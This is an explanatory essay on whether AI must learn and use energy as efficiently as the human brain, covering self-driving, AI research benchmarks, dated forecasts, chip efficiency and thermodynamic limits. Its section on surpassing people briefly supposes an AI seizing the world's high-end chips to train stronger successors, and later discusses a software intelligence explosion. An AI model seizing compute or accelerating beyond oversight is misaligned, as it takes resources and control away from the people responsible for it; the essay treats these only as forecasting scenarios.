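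Kokotajlo also wrote out the best version of that case he could think of. AI that learns slowly might drive lorries or answer phones, but not run companies, lead armies, design chips or write papers on AI theory. By the time it had enough experience, its knowledge would be out of date or it would have made many expensive mistakes. Researchers had also failed for decades to make small networks learn efficiently, so they were unlikely to manage it with large ones in one more decade. He called this a good argument but did not accept it, partly because someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that flight needed a bird's energy efficiency.

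The ten years are only half over, and part of that argument has already failed. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that a large model can learn efficiently within a prompt, though not yet through training.

One weakness of the analogy is that data is less interchangeable than fuel. An airline can make up for an inefficient engine by buying more fuel, which works equally well on every route, but millions of conversations about programming do not replace the missing recordings of psychotherapy. Kokotajlo himself considers flight only weak evidence, and wanted someone to study many other inventions that have a counterpart in nature.

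### Learning to drive

Driving is the most common example in this debate because a teenager can learn it in about 20 hours, while Tesla and Waymo have needed far more. Bouchard considers driving routine work and argues that if inefficient learners cannot master it, they must be even further from mastering science, management and journalism.

The companies were too optimistic. Many executives and engineers predicted that fully driverless cars would be widespread long before now. Cruise, once a leading developer, no longer exists. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022, said in October 2025 that the technology was "nowhere near done" and that remote staff helped the cars more than people realised.

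Limited onboard memory, as well as the data gap, has delayed self-driving cars. The network that steers a car has to run on a computer in the car. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each if nothing else needed the space. The brain has about 3,000 times that many synapses. A typical server for a leading language model has about 70 times as much memory as the car.

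The scaling law for text, with the corrected 2024 constants, gives an idea of how much this could matter. A network with 32 billion parameters would still have an error 0.107 above the minimum after training on unlimited text, while one with 100 trillion parameters would reach the same error after only 630 billion tokens. The law describes text rather than driving, and nobody has tested it on networks that large, so the exact numbers mean little. But they illustrate how a small network can reach a limit that more driving data would not remove.

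Driving also shows that practice in simulation is not enough. Waymo trains its system on billions of simulated miles in a simulator based on a DeepMind world model, and Tesla has a learned simulator too.

Byrnes argues that the car's small computer doesn't explain the gap. If it did, someone could train a general learning program in a data centre on the equivalent of 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds, then teach it to drive in 30 hours. That would have been much easier than what Waymo and Tesla did, and nobody knows how to do it. The 2026 essay agrees that some ideas are missing, but gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, a program that plays Atari games, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That version would need more than 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's computer. If the two years are continuous, they come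 to 17,500 hours, almost 900 times the teenager's practice. Even if this guess is right, most of the gap in driving practice would remain.

Yet by 2026 Waymo's cars had driven about 200 million miles with nobody at the wheel, without the company solving any of this. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) described self-driving cars as safer than human drivers and resistance to them as an obstacle to progress. Bouchard warns that safety is only part of driving well, since a parked car is perfectly safe. Waymo's cars drive only in areas the company has chosen, and people supervised Tesla's 10 billion miles. AI can therefore drive usefully without learning as a teenager does, but it cannot yet drive everywhere a newly licensed teenager could.

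### Unfamiliar problems that a computer can check

Mathematics and programming have gone very differently. In November 2025 Bouchard asked why language models, after generating trillions of tokens, had not produced a single correct, original idea in any academic field. Bouchard doubted that they would even if developers scaled them up by a factor of a million.

A month earlier, Bouchard had told a reader that a model would have an original idea in mathematics if, when asked, it read the literature and produced new proofs. AI has now met that standard. In November 2026, the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. They wrote that the main ideas came entirely from an AI model.

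This result counts against Bouchard's ranking of jobs by difficulty, since AI solved a long-standing research problem before it could drive everywhere. It also suggests that Patel was wrong to divide tasks by how familiar they are. He expected AI to do well at common tasks, which companies can prepare it for, and worse at unfamiliar ones, but a problem that researchers have failed to solve for decades is about as unfamiliar as a task can be. A developer can create the missing data when a computer can easily check the results, as it can with formal proofs and code, because the model can then make as many attempts as the developer will pay for and learn from them.

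Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*. They think language models reason deeply only in fields such as mathematics and programming because people have already given those fields precise concepts and rules. They propose writing down similar structures for medicine, law and other subjects, then using them to generate training examples. The two explanations are hard to separate because the fields with the most precise rules are usually also the ones where answers are easiest to check. If checking is what matters, a detailed map of legal concepts will not help much unless it can also be used to check whether an argument is sound.

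### An AI that chooses experiments

AI research is the most important test, because an AI that could do it might find a way to close the data gap. Bouchard argued that AI could not do this work, because research changes too much for a system that cannot adapt from a small amount of data.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured one part of the job, deciding what experiments to run and what to conclude from them. They wrote eight new problems, on subjects such as choosing training data and modelling people's preferences. A model or a human expert proposed experiments, and a separate AI wrote the code and ran them, so programming skill did not affect the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a data-centre chip. At least two experts attempted each problem, 24 in all, and the best human attempt was the standard.

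The score compares how much chip time the best expert and the model need to reach the same result. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the model scores 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 on average, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost an average of $282 for the model and $9,123 for an expert, including salaries and chip time. The best models' scores had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

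This is not evidence that Opus 5.5 has closed the data gap. The score counts only the chip time that experiments use. It excludes the text the model learned from before the test and the reasoning it did between experiments, which was limited only by a 120-hour deadline. It also does not depend on how many experimental results the model sees. Suppose an expert runs 10 four-hour experiments, and a model reaches the same outcome with 40 half-hour experiments. The model scores 2 because it used half as much chip time, but it saw four times as many results. The test therefore measures how efficiently a researcher uses computing, whereas sample efficiency is how much a learner gets from each observation.

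The test is still relevant to the companies' plan because it shows that a model can choose experiments well even if its own training was extremely inefficient. It also gives an example of computation replacing experience. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Claude Opus 5.0, think for longer between experiments, it used chip time about 1.4 times as efficiently, although its attempts cost 53% more. That estimate is uncertain enough that there may have been no real gain.

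The models had weaknesses too. One of the leading models rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance, whereas the strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored improvements smaller than that. Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for submissions with a component not found in the published literature. There were none among the models' 540 submissions or among the experts', so this is better evidence about what the problems called for than about a difference between people and AI.

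When Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate into the AI Futures team's forecasting model as an illustration, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that skill at choosing experiments grows as quickly in the companies' own research as it does on small problems with clear scores.

### Work that is hard to check

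There is some evidence that progress is slower without a clear score. Jaffe and Sherburn rewrote four of their problems to leave out how the model's work would be marked. Two models' scores fell by about half or more, although four problems are too few to be sure of the effect.

Judgment about which questions are worth studying is harder to grade, because experts disagree. Anthropic tested this by asking models to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs. It estimates that human researchers agree with the test's answers 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, scored 60% when it reasoned at length and 48%, no better than guessing, when it reasoned briefly.

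Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between tasks that are easy to verify and open-ended ones. They have started giving AI long, messy projects, including complete pieces of AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers the leading systems produced. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the exercise with better models. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think its effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change.

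Their results fit Patel's doubts better than the mathematical proofs do. When nobody can quickly judge an attempt, a developer can't produce millions of graded attempts, so a model has to learn from the few that experts have judged. Human sample efficiency should matter most on such tasks. But a rejected paper doesn't show that poor sample efficiency caused the failure. The system might have lost track of a long project or misjudged what reviewers wanted, and some of these faults may disappear in the next models.

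### Predictions with dates

Several forecasts and claims depended on whether AI could make progress before it learned as efficiently as people. Some can already be marked.

| Who and when | Prediction or claim | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code in "three to six months" | Missed for code in general, though he said in October 2025 that it was true within Anthropic |
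| Bouchard, October 2025 | "I don't expect that performance on agentic tasks will rapidly improve" | Wrong |
| A reader replying to Bouchard, October 2025 | AI will build new proofs from existing mathematics "in the next two years" | Right after about one year |
| Bouchard, November 2025 | Even models a million times larger might not produce "their first novel and correct idea" | Wrong |
| Bouchard, November 2025 | Less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of AGI by the end of 2032 | Undecided |
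| Patel, 2026 | "more demand for human software engineers in 2028 than there is now" | Undecided |

On agentic tasks, in which an AI acts on its own over many steps, METR's time horizon for the best models at least tripled during 2026.

Amodei's error differs in kind from Bouchard's. Amodei was right that models could soon write most of a company's code, but he overestimated how quickly others would use them that way. Geoffrey Hinton was also too early in predicting, in 2016, that AI would take over radiologists' work by 2021. Neither error shows that AI had to learn more efficiently before these predictions could come true, since slow adoption or other weaknesses in AI could also explain the errors.

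The record has weakened Bouchard's reading the most. Bouchard argued that inefficient learning would prevent AI from having original ideas and doing research, but AI has now produced original ideas and done part of the research. The points about changing conditions and missing data still hold for work that is hard to check. The forecast may also come true because of how Bouchard defines AGI. It must learn from as little data as a person does, so an AI could transform science by 2032 without qualifying.

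Patel's economic argument has held up well, although AI has handled unfamiliar problems better than he expected wherever a computer can check the answers. His bet on software engineers will be a useful test of how much of their job is hard to check. The test will be imperfect because cheaper software could create enough new work to raise demand for engineers even if AI does most of what they do now.

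Byrnes's forecast is almost untested. The success of language models weakens the case that something essential is missing from them, but it does not affect his estimate of the brain's computation. Because he expects very little warning, each year without a breakthrough is only slight evidence against his forecast.

The 2026 essay was right that inefficient learners could be powerful, but its claim that known methods can close most of the data gap is unproven. Someone could test it by training a leading model on a hundredth of the usual text and measuring the computation required. If the model did as well as before but needed far more computation, that would support the essay's view that using less data requires more computation. If it did as well with far less computation, Byrnes's cheap and sudden AGI would become much more plausible.

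## What does the brain's 20-watt budget show, and have forecasts based on it held up?

The brain shows that general intelligence can run on very little power. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this point in *But won't we run out of data*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, using the whole body's 100 watts rather than the brain's 20. They doubt that a shortage of electricity will stop AI. Other writers, more pessimistic about AI's prospects, have concluded from its energy use that it will run out of power, that it needs chips built like brains, or that people will remain cheaper.

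AI's energy use looks 100,000 times worse than the brain's on one measure and 20 times better on another.

### Training a person and training a model

A brain running at 20 watts for 18 years uses about 3.2 megawatt-hours (MWh):

20 watts × 158,000 hours ≈ 3.2 million watt-hours

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 310,000 MWh to train Grok 4, about 100,000 times as much. The estimate starts from 246 million hours of work by Nvidia's H100 chips, each drawing up to 700 watts. Epoch AI doubles the total to cover other computing equipment, adds 20% for cooling and power losses, and subtracts a quarter because the equipment rarely draws full power. The number of chip-hours is uncertain because xAI has said little about the training.

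Both sides of this comparison leave things out. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives figures for three AI developers. At each one, the final training run took less than a quarter of the computing used for research and development, and experiments and abandoned models took the rest.

A child's brain needs a body, a home and a school, which also use energy. The United States uses about 81 MWh of energy per person per year, or 1,450 MWh by the age of 18. By this measure, training Grok 4 took as much energy as about 210 American childhoods. Most of the 1,450 MWh has little to do with learning, so the energy an education takes is somewhere between that figure and the 3.2 MWh used by the brain alone.

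A company can also copy a trained model, as in Patel's argument about the cost of training. If Grok 4 did the work of 100,000 people, its training would use no more energy per worker than a brain uses in 18 years of learning. If the company replaced the model every year, each model would have to do the work of about 4 million people, because a person's 18 years of learning support a career of perhaps 40 years. That is still far fewer than the billion people who used ChatGPT each week in June 2026. Spread over a billion users, the 310,000 MWh used to train Grok 4 comes to 310 watt-hours (Wh) each, which would run a brain for less than 16 hours.

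### The energy in a finished piece of work

Estimates of the energy used for an ordinary chatbot reply agree well. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues) estimates a median of 0.31 Wh for a large, well-run service. Google reported 0.24 Wh for its Gemini models, and OpenAI's Sam Altman gave 0.34 Wh for ChatGPT. Ostrovsky estimates 0.6 Wh for a reply from a free chatbot, including a share of the energy used to develop the model.

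A brain uses 0.31 Wh in 56 seconds. If a person needs ten minutes to write an equally good answer, their brain uses 3.3 Wh and their body about 17 Wh, so the chatbot uses much less energy.

AI agents use far more energy because they work through many steps. In *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, Couch (2026) estimated the energy for each kind of token and applied those estimates to logs of his own sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Zeke Hausfather made a similar estimate in *The real energy use of agentic AI* (The Climate Brink, 2026). Over eight weeks, his 1,138 prompts set off more than 14,000 runs of the model and 3.2 billion tokens of processing. He estimates that this used 170 kilowatt-hours (kWh), or about 150 Wh per prompt.

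| Work done by AI | Energy | Would run a brain for | Would run a whole body for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median chatbot reply (Oviedo and colleagues) | 0.31 Wh | 56 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Median coding session (Couch) | 41 Wh | 2 hours | 25 minutes |
| Median coding session (Hausfather) | 600 Wh | 30 hours | 6 hours |
| Average day of coding sessions (Hausfather) | 3,000 Wh | 6 days | 30 hours |

If one of Hausfather's median sessions did work that would have taken him more than six hours, it used less energy than his body would have. The threshold is 30 hours if only his brain's energy is counted. Neither he nor Couch published how long the work would have taken without AI, so nobody can tell from their logs whether the AI used less energy than they would have.

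About 96% of Hausfather's tokens came from the agent rereading what it had already processed, and only 0.4% were new text or code. Dividing the total energy by the new tokens alone gives about 48 joules per token, as much as a brain uses in 2.4 seconds. Many people take longer than that to write a token when they have to think about each sentence. The energy figures are rough because Anthropic does not publish its energy use per token. Hausfather assumed that rereading a token takes 10% of the energy of reading it for the first time, the same ratio as in Anthropic's prices. Other methods and assumptions gave him totals from 70 to 330 kWh.

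A person's brain draws 20 watts whether or not the person is working. When an AI agent takes over a task, its electricity use therefore adds to total energy consumption, even if the agent does the task more efficiently.

### Operations per joule

Dividing the brain's estimated speed by its 20-watt power use gives an estimate of its operations per joule. Carlsmith's best guess of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s gives 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule, while the bottom of his range, 10¹³ FLOP/s, gives 5 × 10¹¹.

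Nvidia rates the H100 at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. At 700 watts, that is 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, and using less precise 8-bit numbers doubles it to about 2.8 × 10¹². Hausfather reports that the newer B300, at the lowest precision it supports, is 3.8 times as efficient as the H100. Multiplying the 8-bit figure by 3.8 gives about 1.1 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule. Low precision is a reasonable basis for comparison with the brain because a synapse probably stores only a few bits.

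| | FLOP per joule |
|---|---|
| Grok 4's training, including the rest of the data centre | 4.5 × 10¹¹ |
| Brain, at 10¹³ FLOP/s | 5 × 10¹¹ |
| H100 chip, 16-bit | 1.4 × 10¹² |
| B300 chip, lowest precision | 1.1 × 10¹³ |
| Brain, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 5 × 10¹³ |
| Brain, at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 5 × 10¹⁵ |

The B300 is therefore about 20 times more efficient than the brain, or about 5 or 450 times less efficient, depending on which estimate of the brain's speed is right. The chip's rating overstates AI's efficiency in practice because, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, such chips draw only about 40% of the power in an AI data centre and rarely reach their top speed.

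These figures help explain the 100,000-fold gap in training energy. If the brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it does 5.7 × 10²³ FLOP in 18 years. Grok 4's training took about 900 times as much computation, on hardware that was about 110 times less efficient. If the brain runs at 10¹³ FLOP/s, Grok 4's hardware was about as efficient as the brain, and nearly the whole gap came from doing almost 90,000 times as much computation. So we can't tell from the 20-watt figure whether AI's problem is inefficient hardware or learning that takes too much computation unless we know how much computation the brain does.

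FLOP per joule also leaves out the energy used to move data. A synapse stores its strength where it acts on a signal, but most chips fetch parameters from separate memory. Jacob Cannell estimated in *Brain Efficiency*, using chip figures from 2021, that reading a brain-sized network from memory once would take about 3,000 joules. Doing this 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts, or 15,000 times the brain's power. A company can spread this energy use over many copies of the model by running them together, since the chips then read each parameter only once for all the copies. With 1,000 copies, the 300 kilowatts come to 300 watts each.

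### The least energy a computation can use

Landauer's limit follows from what happens when a computer erases a bit. The bit ends up as 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before, so two possible states become one. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow the number of possible states to shrink overall, so the computer must make up for it by releasing heat into its surroundings. The physicist Rolf Landauer published the result in 1961:

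minimum energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

T is the temperature in kelvin, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, the minimum is 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, or about 0.02 electronvolts (eV).

If 10¹⁴ spikes reach the brain's synapses each second, the brain uses 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each one, about 70 million times Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. Some of that gap may not be waste, since a synapse may do much more than erase one bit, and some of the energy keeps cells alive. Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that the brain's computation was "something like half a million times less efficient" than the limit, because neurons have to pump thousands of charged particles in and out before they can fire again. He took this as a sign that engineers could build a far more efficient mind.

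### Cannell's case that the brain is near the limit

Cannell argues that 0.02 eV is the wrong standard for a working computer. A switch that uses that little energy gives the wrong result almost half the time, because thermal noise disturbs it. At 0.1 eV it fails about 1% of the time, and at 1 eV about once in 10²⁵ operations.

He also thinks a synapse does something harder than flipping a switch, because it multiplies an incoming signal by the synapse's own strength. It does this through a flow of charged particles, which is noisy, so a more precise answer needs many more particles. By his estimate, 8-bit precision takes about 100,000 particles at 0.1 eV each, or 10,000 eV per multiplication. At 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ multiplications a second, that comes to about 0.1 to 1 watt.

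Signals must then travel along the brain's wiring. Cannell treats a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, and assumes a minimum energy for passing a bit from one tile to the next. This adds 0.1 to 1 watt. He puts the brain's actual power at 10 watts, half the usual figure, and concludes that evolution came within about a factor of ten of what is possible for a brain of that size.

How close the brain is to the practical limit of energy efficiency affects how suddenly AI could surpass people. If the brain were a million times less efficient than the limit, hardware could keep improving for perhaps two decades after matching it, and an AI that was good at designing chips might make that period much shorter. If the brain is already close to the limit, machines will match its efficiency only when chips have almost stopped improving, which leaves little room for a sudden leap in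 hardware.

### Objections to the physics

DaemonicSigil replied in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023) that Cannell had confused the limits of physics with those of engineering. Holding a bit reliably takes more energy, but a machine can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. A digital circuit could in principle multiply two 8-bit numbers for under 0.32 eV, so a computer need not copy the synapse's noisy method. There is also no minimum energy for moving a bit, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

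Cannell answered that he meant only the kind of computer people know how to build, and that hardly anyone was working on machines that recover their energy. He agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation". This is a large concession about how good a future machine could be, but a smaller one about what will happen in the next few years.

A prize contest then tested his numbers. One winner, spxtr, calculated from the losses in a real coaxial cable that it would carry a bit for about 0.05 femtojoules per millimetre, about 200 times less than Cannell's minimum. Steven Byrnes argued that the row of tiles was a bad model of a wire, because the voltage on a short wire rises almost everywhere at once and no bit gets copied from place to place. The contest's organiser, who had once given a talk on Cannell's ideas, reported in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*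 (2023) that he had become "much more skeptical" of them. The coaxial cable disproves a minimum that was supposed to hold for all ordinary wires, though a cable that thick doesn't show how well engineers can wire a chip.

The physicists Open Philanthropy interviewed for Carlsmith's report emphasised different points. Jess Riedel considers it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near Landauer's limit (*Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel*, 2020). David Wolpert presumes that evolution has highly optimised the brain's energy use, because the brain needs so much energy to run (*A conversation with Professor David Wolpert*, 2020). Both could be right, since evolution may have done very well with biological materials and the space inside a skull, yet still be far from what other materials allow.

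### Why an inefficient AI could still surpass people

Even if Cannell were right about the physics, AI could exceed the brain by using more power. Commenting on Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), habryka wrote that a superintelligence would "just make a brain the size of a factory". The size of the skull and the energy the body can spare limit a human brain, but they don't limit a data centre.

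Cannell does not deny this. He was arguing against a scenario in which an AI becomes vastly more capable within hours or days, before anyone could build a factory. But this argument depends mostly on how many chips already exist. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), he estimated that the world had fewer than a million high-end AI chips. An AI that seized them all would get about 10²⁶ FLOP a day, which he thought was too little to train successors far beyond human level in a week.

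That restraint has weakened quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that a single site, xAI's Colossus 2, would have the computing power of 1.4 million H100s in 2026. At full speed, it could do about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP a day, more than Cannell's estimate for the whole world three years earlier. According to Epoch AI, the chip company Broadcom shipped the equivalent of 2 million more H100s in the third quarter of 2026. Chips became more efficient over those years, but companies also bought many more of them.

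### Has AI run out of power?

Warnings that electricity will hold AI back are still common. In June 2026, eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid* opened with "AI's next bottleneck may be electricity, not chips." *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the think tank CSIS, described a "severe near-term supply crunch."

Power for AI has kept growing so far. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that in November the computing equipment at Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site could draw 1,037 megawatts. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Colossus 2 had reached 946 megawatts and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had reached 824. Epoch AI also found that the computing capacity of the largest site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. All AI data centres together could draw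 about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

Companies have built their own power supply when a grid connection would take too long. xAI used gas turbines to get a 140-megawatt data centre running in 122 days. Levels of nitrogen dioxide, a pollutant, then spiked in nearby parts of Memphis. In the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states, wholesale electricity cost 76% more in early 2026 than a year earlier, and Ostrovsky cites a market monitor's finding that data centres caused up to a quarter of the rise. Shortages have therefore made power more expensive and more polluting in some places without stopping the growth.

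The next few years will be a harder test. Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, forecast that the largest training runs would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. They based this on growth of at least 2.2-fold a year, and cautioned that the supply of so much power was uncertain. If the largest site grew at that rate from New Carlisle's present size, it would reach about 3.4 gigawatts by the spring of 2028. Epoch AI expects the largest site by then, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, to have only 2.3 gigawatts. Companies can link several sites for one training run, as Google DeepMind has already done, so the lower end of the forecast looks within reach. The upper end would require much more capacity than anyone has started to build.

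People have also overestimated how much electricity computing would use. McKibben, in *Hey Grok, What's a Waste of Energy?*, recalls that the American coal industry claimed in 1999 that information technology would need half the country's electricity by 2020. According to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?*, data centres now use about 5%, and those focused on AI probably about 2%. Extending today's growth in AI's power use for decades risks repeating that error, since demand may slow and chips will improve.

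### Has AI needed brain-like chips?

Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain's layout. They keep memory and computation in the same place, and many compute only when a signal arrives, as neurons do. This saves most of the energy that ordinary chips use to move data.

In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell wrote that if brains are extremely efficient, AGI "necessarily becomes neuromorphic or brain-like". In April 2023 he predicted that fully closing the energy gap with the brain would require neuromorphic computing. But he did not expect neuromorphic chips to be very practical until ordinary chips had mostly stopped improving. He thought AGI could arrive before then, on ordinary chips using about a kilowatt per copy.

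The stronger claim, that human-level AI cannot arrive without brain-like hardware, has held up poorly. AI running on graphics chips and similar processors has learned to prove theorems, write software and choose experiments, with no need for neuromorphic chips. The claim is not quite refuted, because AI still falls short at some work. When Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models real tasks from its own office in November 2026, none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. But nothing in those failures suggests that the models needed a different kind of chip.

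Ordinary chips have also kept getting more efficient. The leading ones gain about 40% a year, and at that rate they would improve about 30-fold in a decade. Hausfather reports a 150-fold gain since 2016, which includes the gain from moving to less precise arithmetic. Cannell's weaker prediction, that only neuromorphic chips will fully match the brain, remains open. Ordinary chips have already passed the brain in operations per joule if it does only 10¹³ FLOP/s, but if it does 10¹⁵ they are still behind, and the energy they use to move data puts them further behind.

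A related forecast of his has already proved wrong, at least on ordinary definitions of AGI. In 2023 he predicted that AGI would need about as much training compute as GPT-4 had. He based this on the computation a brain does in 30 years, which he considered a good guide because he thought the brain was efficient. GPT-6 Astra may have had 50 times as much training compute as GPT-4, and people still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

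### Has electricity kept AI dearer than people?

An AI that needed 1,000 times as much power as a brain to do a person's job at the same speed would draw 20 kilowatts. At the 8 to 20 cents per kWh that Epoch AI assumes for xAI, the electricity would cost $1.60 to $4 an hour, less than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. For the electricity alone to cost as much as that wage, the AI would have to draw roughly 1,800 to 4,500 times as much power as a brain.

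Chips and buildings cost far more than electricity. At the same prices, the electricity for training Grok 4 cost $25 million to $62 million, or 5 to 13% of the $490 million total. Epoch AI has also modelled a one-gigawatt data centre and estimated that owning and running it costs $8.5 million per megawatt per year. At that rate, the 20-kilowatt AI would cost about $19 an hour. It would be too expensive for some low-paid work but not for programming or law, and its cost would depend more on chip prices than on electricity prices.

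Actual use is much cheaper than this example. The electricity Hausfather's agents use on an average day would cost between 24 and 60 cents. That covers only the work they did under his direction, not a whole job.

The energy needed for a given result has been falling quickly. Google reported that a year of improvements to models, software and chips cut the energy used by the median Gemini prompt by a factor of 33. Oviedo and colleagues think recent advances could together cut energy use by a further factor of 8 to 20. Total consumption has still risen because people ask for more. One of Hausfather's prompts to an agent uses about 600 times as much energy as a median chatbot prompt, an increase that is much larger than the reduction Google reported.

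Nobody has good measurements of how energy per completed job is changing. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a forum post that tries to estimate the energy of AI labour, says that AI work may not correspond neatly to human workdays and that token prices may not show how much electricity a model uses. Even if energy per token falls, a finished project could take more energy than before if agents use many more tokens on it.

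In April 2023 Cannell forecast that people would remain useful for physical work, "as highly efficient general purpose robots", long after AI in data centres had taken most of the better-paid intellectual jobs. AI has not yet taken those jobs, so the forecast is untested. Energy matters more to a robot that carries its own battery than to a data centre. But a robot that drew ten times as much power as a human body would use only 8 to 20 cents of electricity an hour, so whether it replaces anyone will probably depend on its price and skill.

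## What does the brain suggest about how much further AI can improve?

Some researchers use the brain to estimate how much AI software (everything besides chips, including algorithms and training data) could improve. The room for improvement matters most for a software intelligence explosion, a scenario in which AI speeds up AI research so much that progress keeps accelerating without more chips.

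### Adding up to twelve orders of magnitude

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough note from a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, estimates how much improvement remains. It starts with the 10²⁴ FLOP of a human lifetime's learning, the same figure as in Cotra's lifetime anchor. It then guesses that GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ FLOP to train, on the assumption that GPT-6 would be as far beyond GPT-4 as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-2. If each of GPT-6's computations were as useful as one of the brain's, its training would be 100,000 times less efficient than a person's learning:

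10²⁹ ÷ 10²⁴ = 10⁵, or five orders of magnitude

The brain is unlikely to be the best possible learner, so Forethought adds another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude. That makes 9 to 15 in total, with a midpoint of 12.

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden explain the additional gains in a longer paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), which lists seven advantages that an AI could have over a human learner.

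| Possible advantage over human learning | Gain |
|---|---|
| Much more training for a network of a given size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Studying only what is relevant to the job | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical limits, such as slow signals | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining and extending the differences that make some people cleverer | 3 to 10 times |
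| A better learning algorithm than evolution found | 3 to 30 times |
| Copies that share their thoughts directly instead of through language | 3 to 10 times |

The low figures multiply to about 10⁴ and the high ones to about 10¹⁴. Davidson and Houlden lowered the upper end to 10¹⁰ because 10¹⁴ seemed extreme and some of the gains might overlap.

The gains from relevant study, better teaching and direct communication don't depend on the comparison with the brain, since they could help almost any learner. Together they account for between 1.4 and 4.5 orders of magnitude. The gains from escaping physical limits and from a better algorithm start from the brain, but their sizes are guesses. So there is a working example for only the first five of Forethought's twelve orders of magnitude.

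The largest item in the table does use a fact about the brain, its number of synapses. A person has about 10¹⁴ synapses but has lived for only about 10⁹ seconds by the age of 30. If each synapse counts as a parameter and each second as a data point, the brain gets about 10⁻⁵ data points per parameter, far fewer than the 20 that suit a language model. Davidson and Houlden report a calculation that a better balance between parameters and data would give the same performance with 4.5 orders of magnitude less computation.

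By DeepMind's scaling law, the better-balanced learner in that calculation would have roughly 300 million connections, about 1/300,000 as many as a brain has, and would train on about 250 years of experience. It is hard to believe that such a small network could match a person. Davidson and Houlden accept that the brain may follow a different scaling law, and the low end of their range for this gain is only a factor of ten.

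Davidson and Houlden intend their gains above the brain to mean that the same training compute would produce a far more capable system. They think the compute needed for a fixed ability could fall by much less. So twelve orders of magnitude also doesn't mean that someone could train GPT-6 with 10¹⁷ FLOP, an amount of computation that the gaming card in Byrnes's forecast could do in 20 minutes.

Forethought estimates how much more efficient chips could become using Landauer's limit rather than the brain. It calculates that an ordinary computer could reach about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, some 6.5 orders of magnitude beyond today's chips. At Carlsmith's best guess for its speed, the brain is only about five times as efficient as today's chips, so it would be a very conservative guide to how much hardware can improve.

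### Changing the brain estimate

Each tenfold increase in the estimate of the brain's computation lowers the total by one order of magnitude, because it makes human learning look less efficient. The table covers all of Carlsmith's range. Its last column replaces Forethought's guess for GPT-6 with 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly what GPT-6 Astra is thought to have used.

| Computation in a human lifetime (FLOP) | Total room, model trained with 10²⁹ FLOP | Total room, model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP |
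|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 11 to 17 orders of magnitude | 9 to 15 |
| 10²³ | 10 to 16 | 8 to 14 |
| 10²⁴ | 9 to 15 | 7 to 13 |
| 10²⁵ | 8 to 14 | 6 to 12 |
| 10²⁶ | 7 to 13 | 5 to 11 |

If the brain estimate were ten times higher or lower, Forethought's midpoint would move from 12 orders of magnitude to 11 or 13. That change is small compared with the six orders of magnitude between the low and high guesses for the further gains.

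The gap between AI and the brain depends as much on the size of the training run as on the brain. Forethought's guess for GPT-6 was about 100 times too high, and correcting it shrinks the gap from five orders of magnitude to three. But this correction is right only if GPT-6 Astra is as capable as the person in the comparison. If matching a person at every kind of work would take 10²⁹ FLOP with the same methods, the gap is still five orders of magnitude.

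### How the distance affects an explosion

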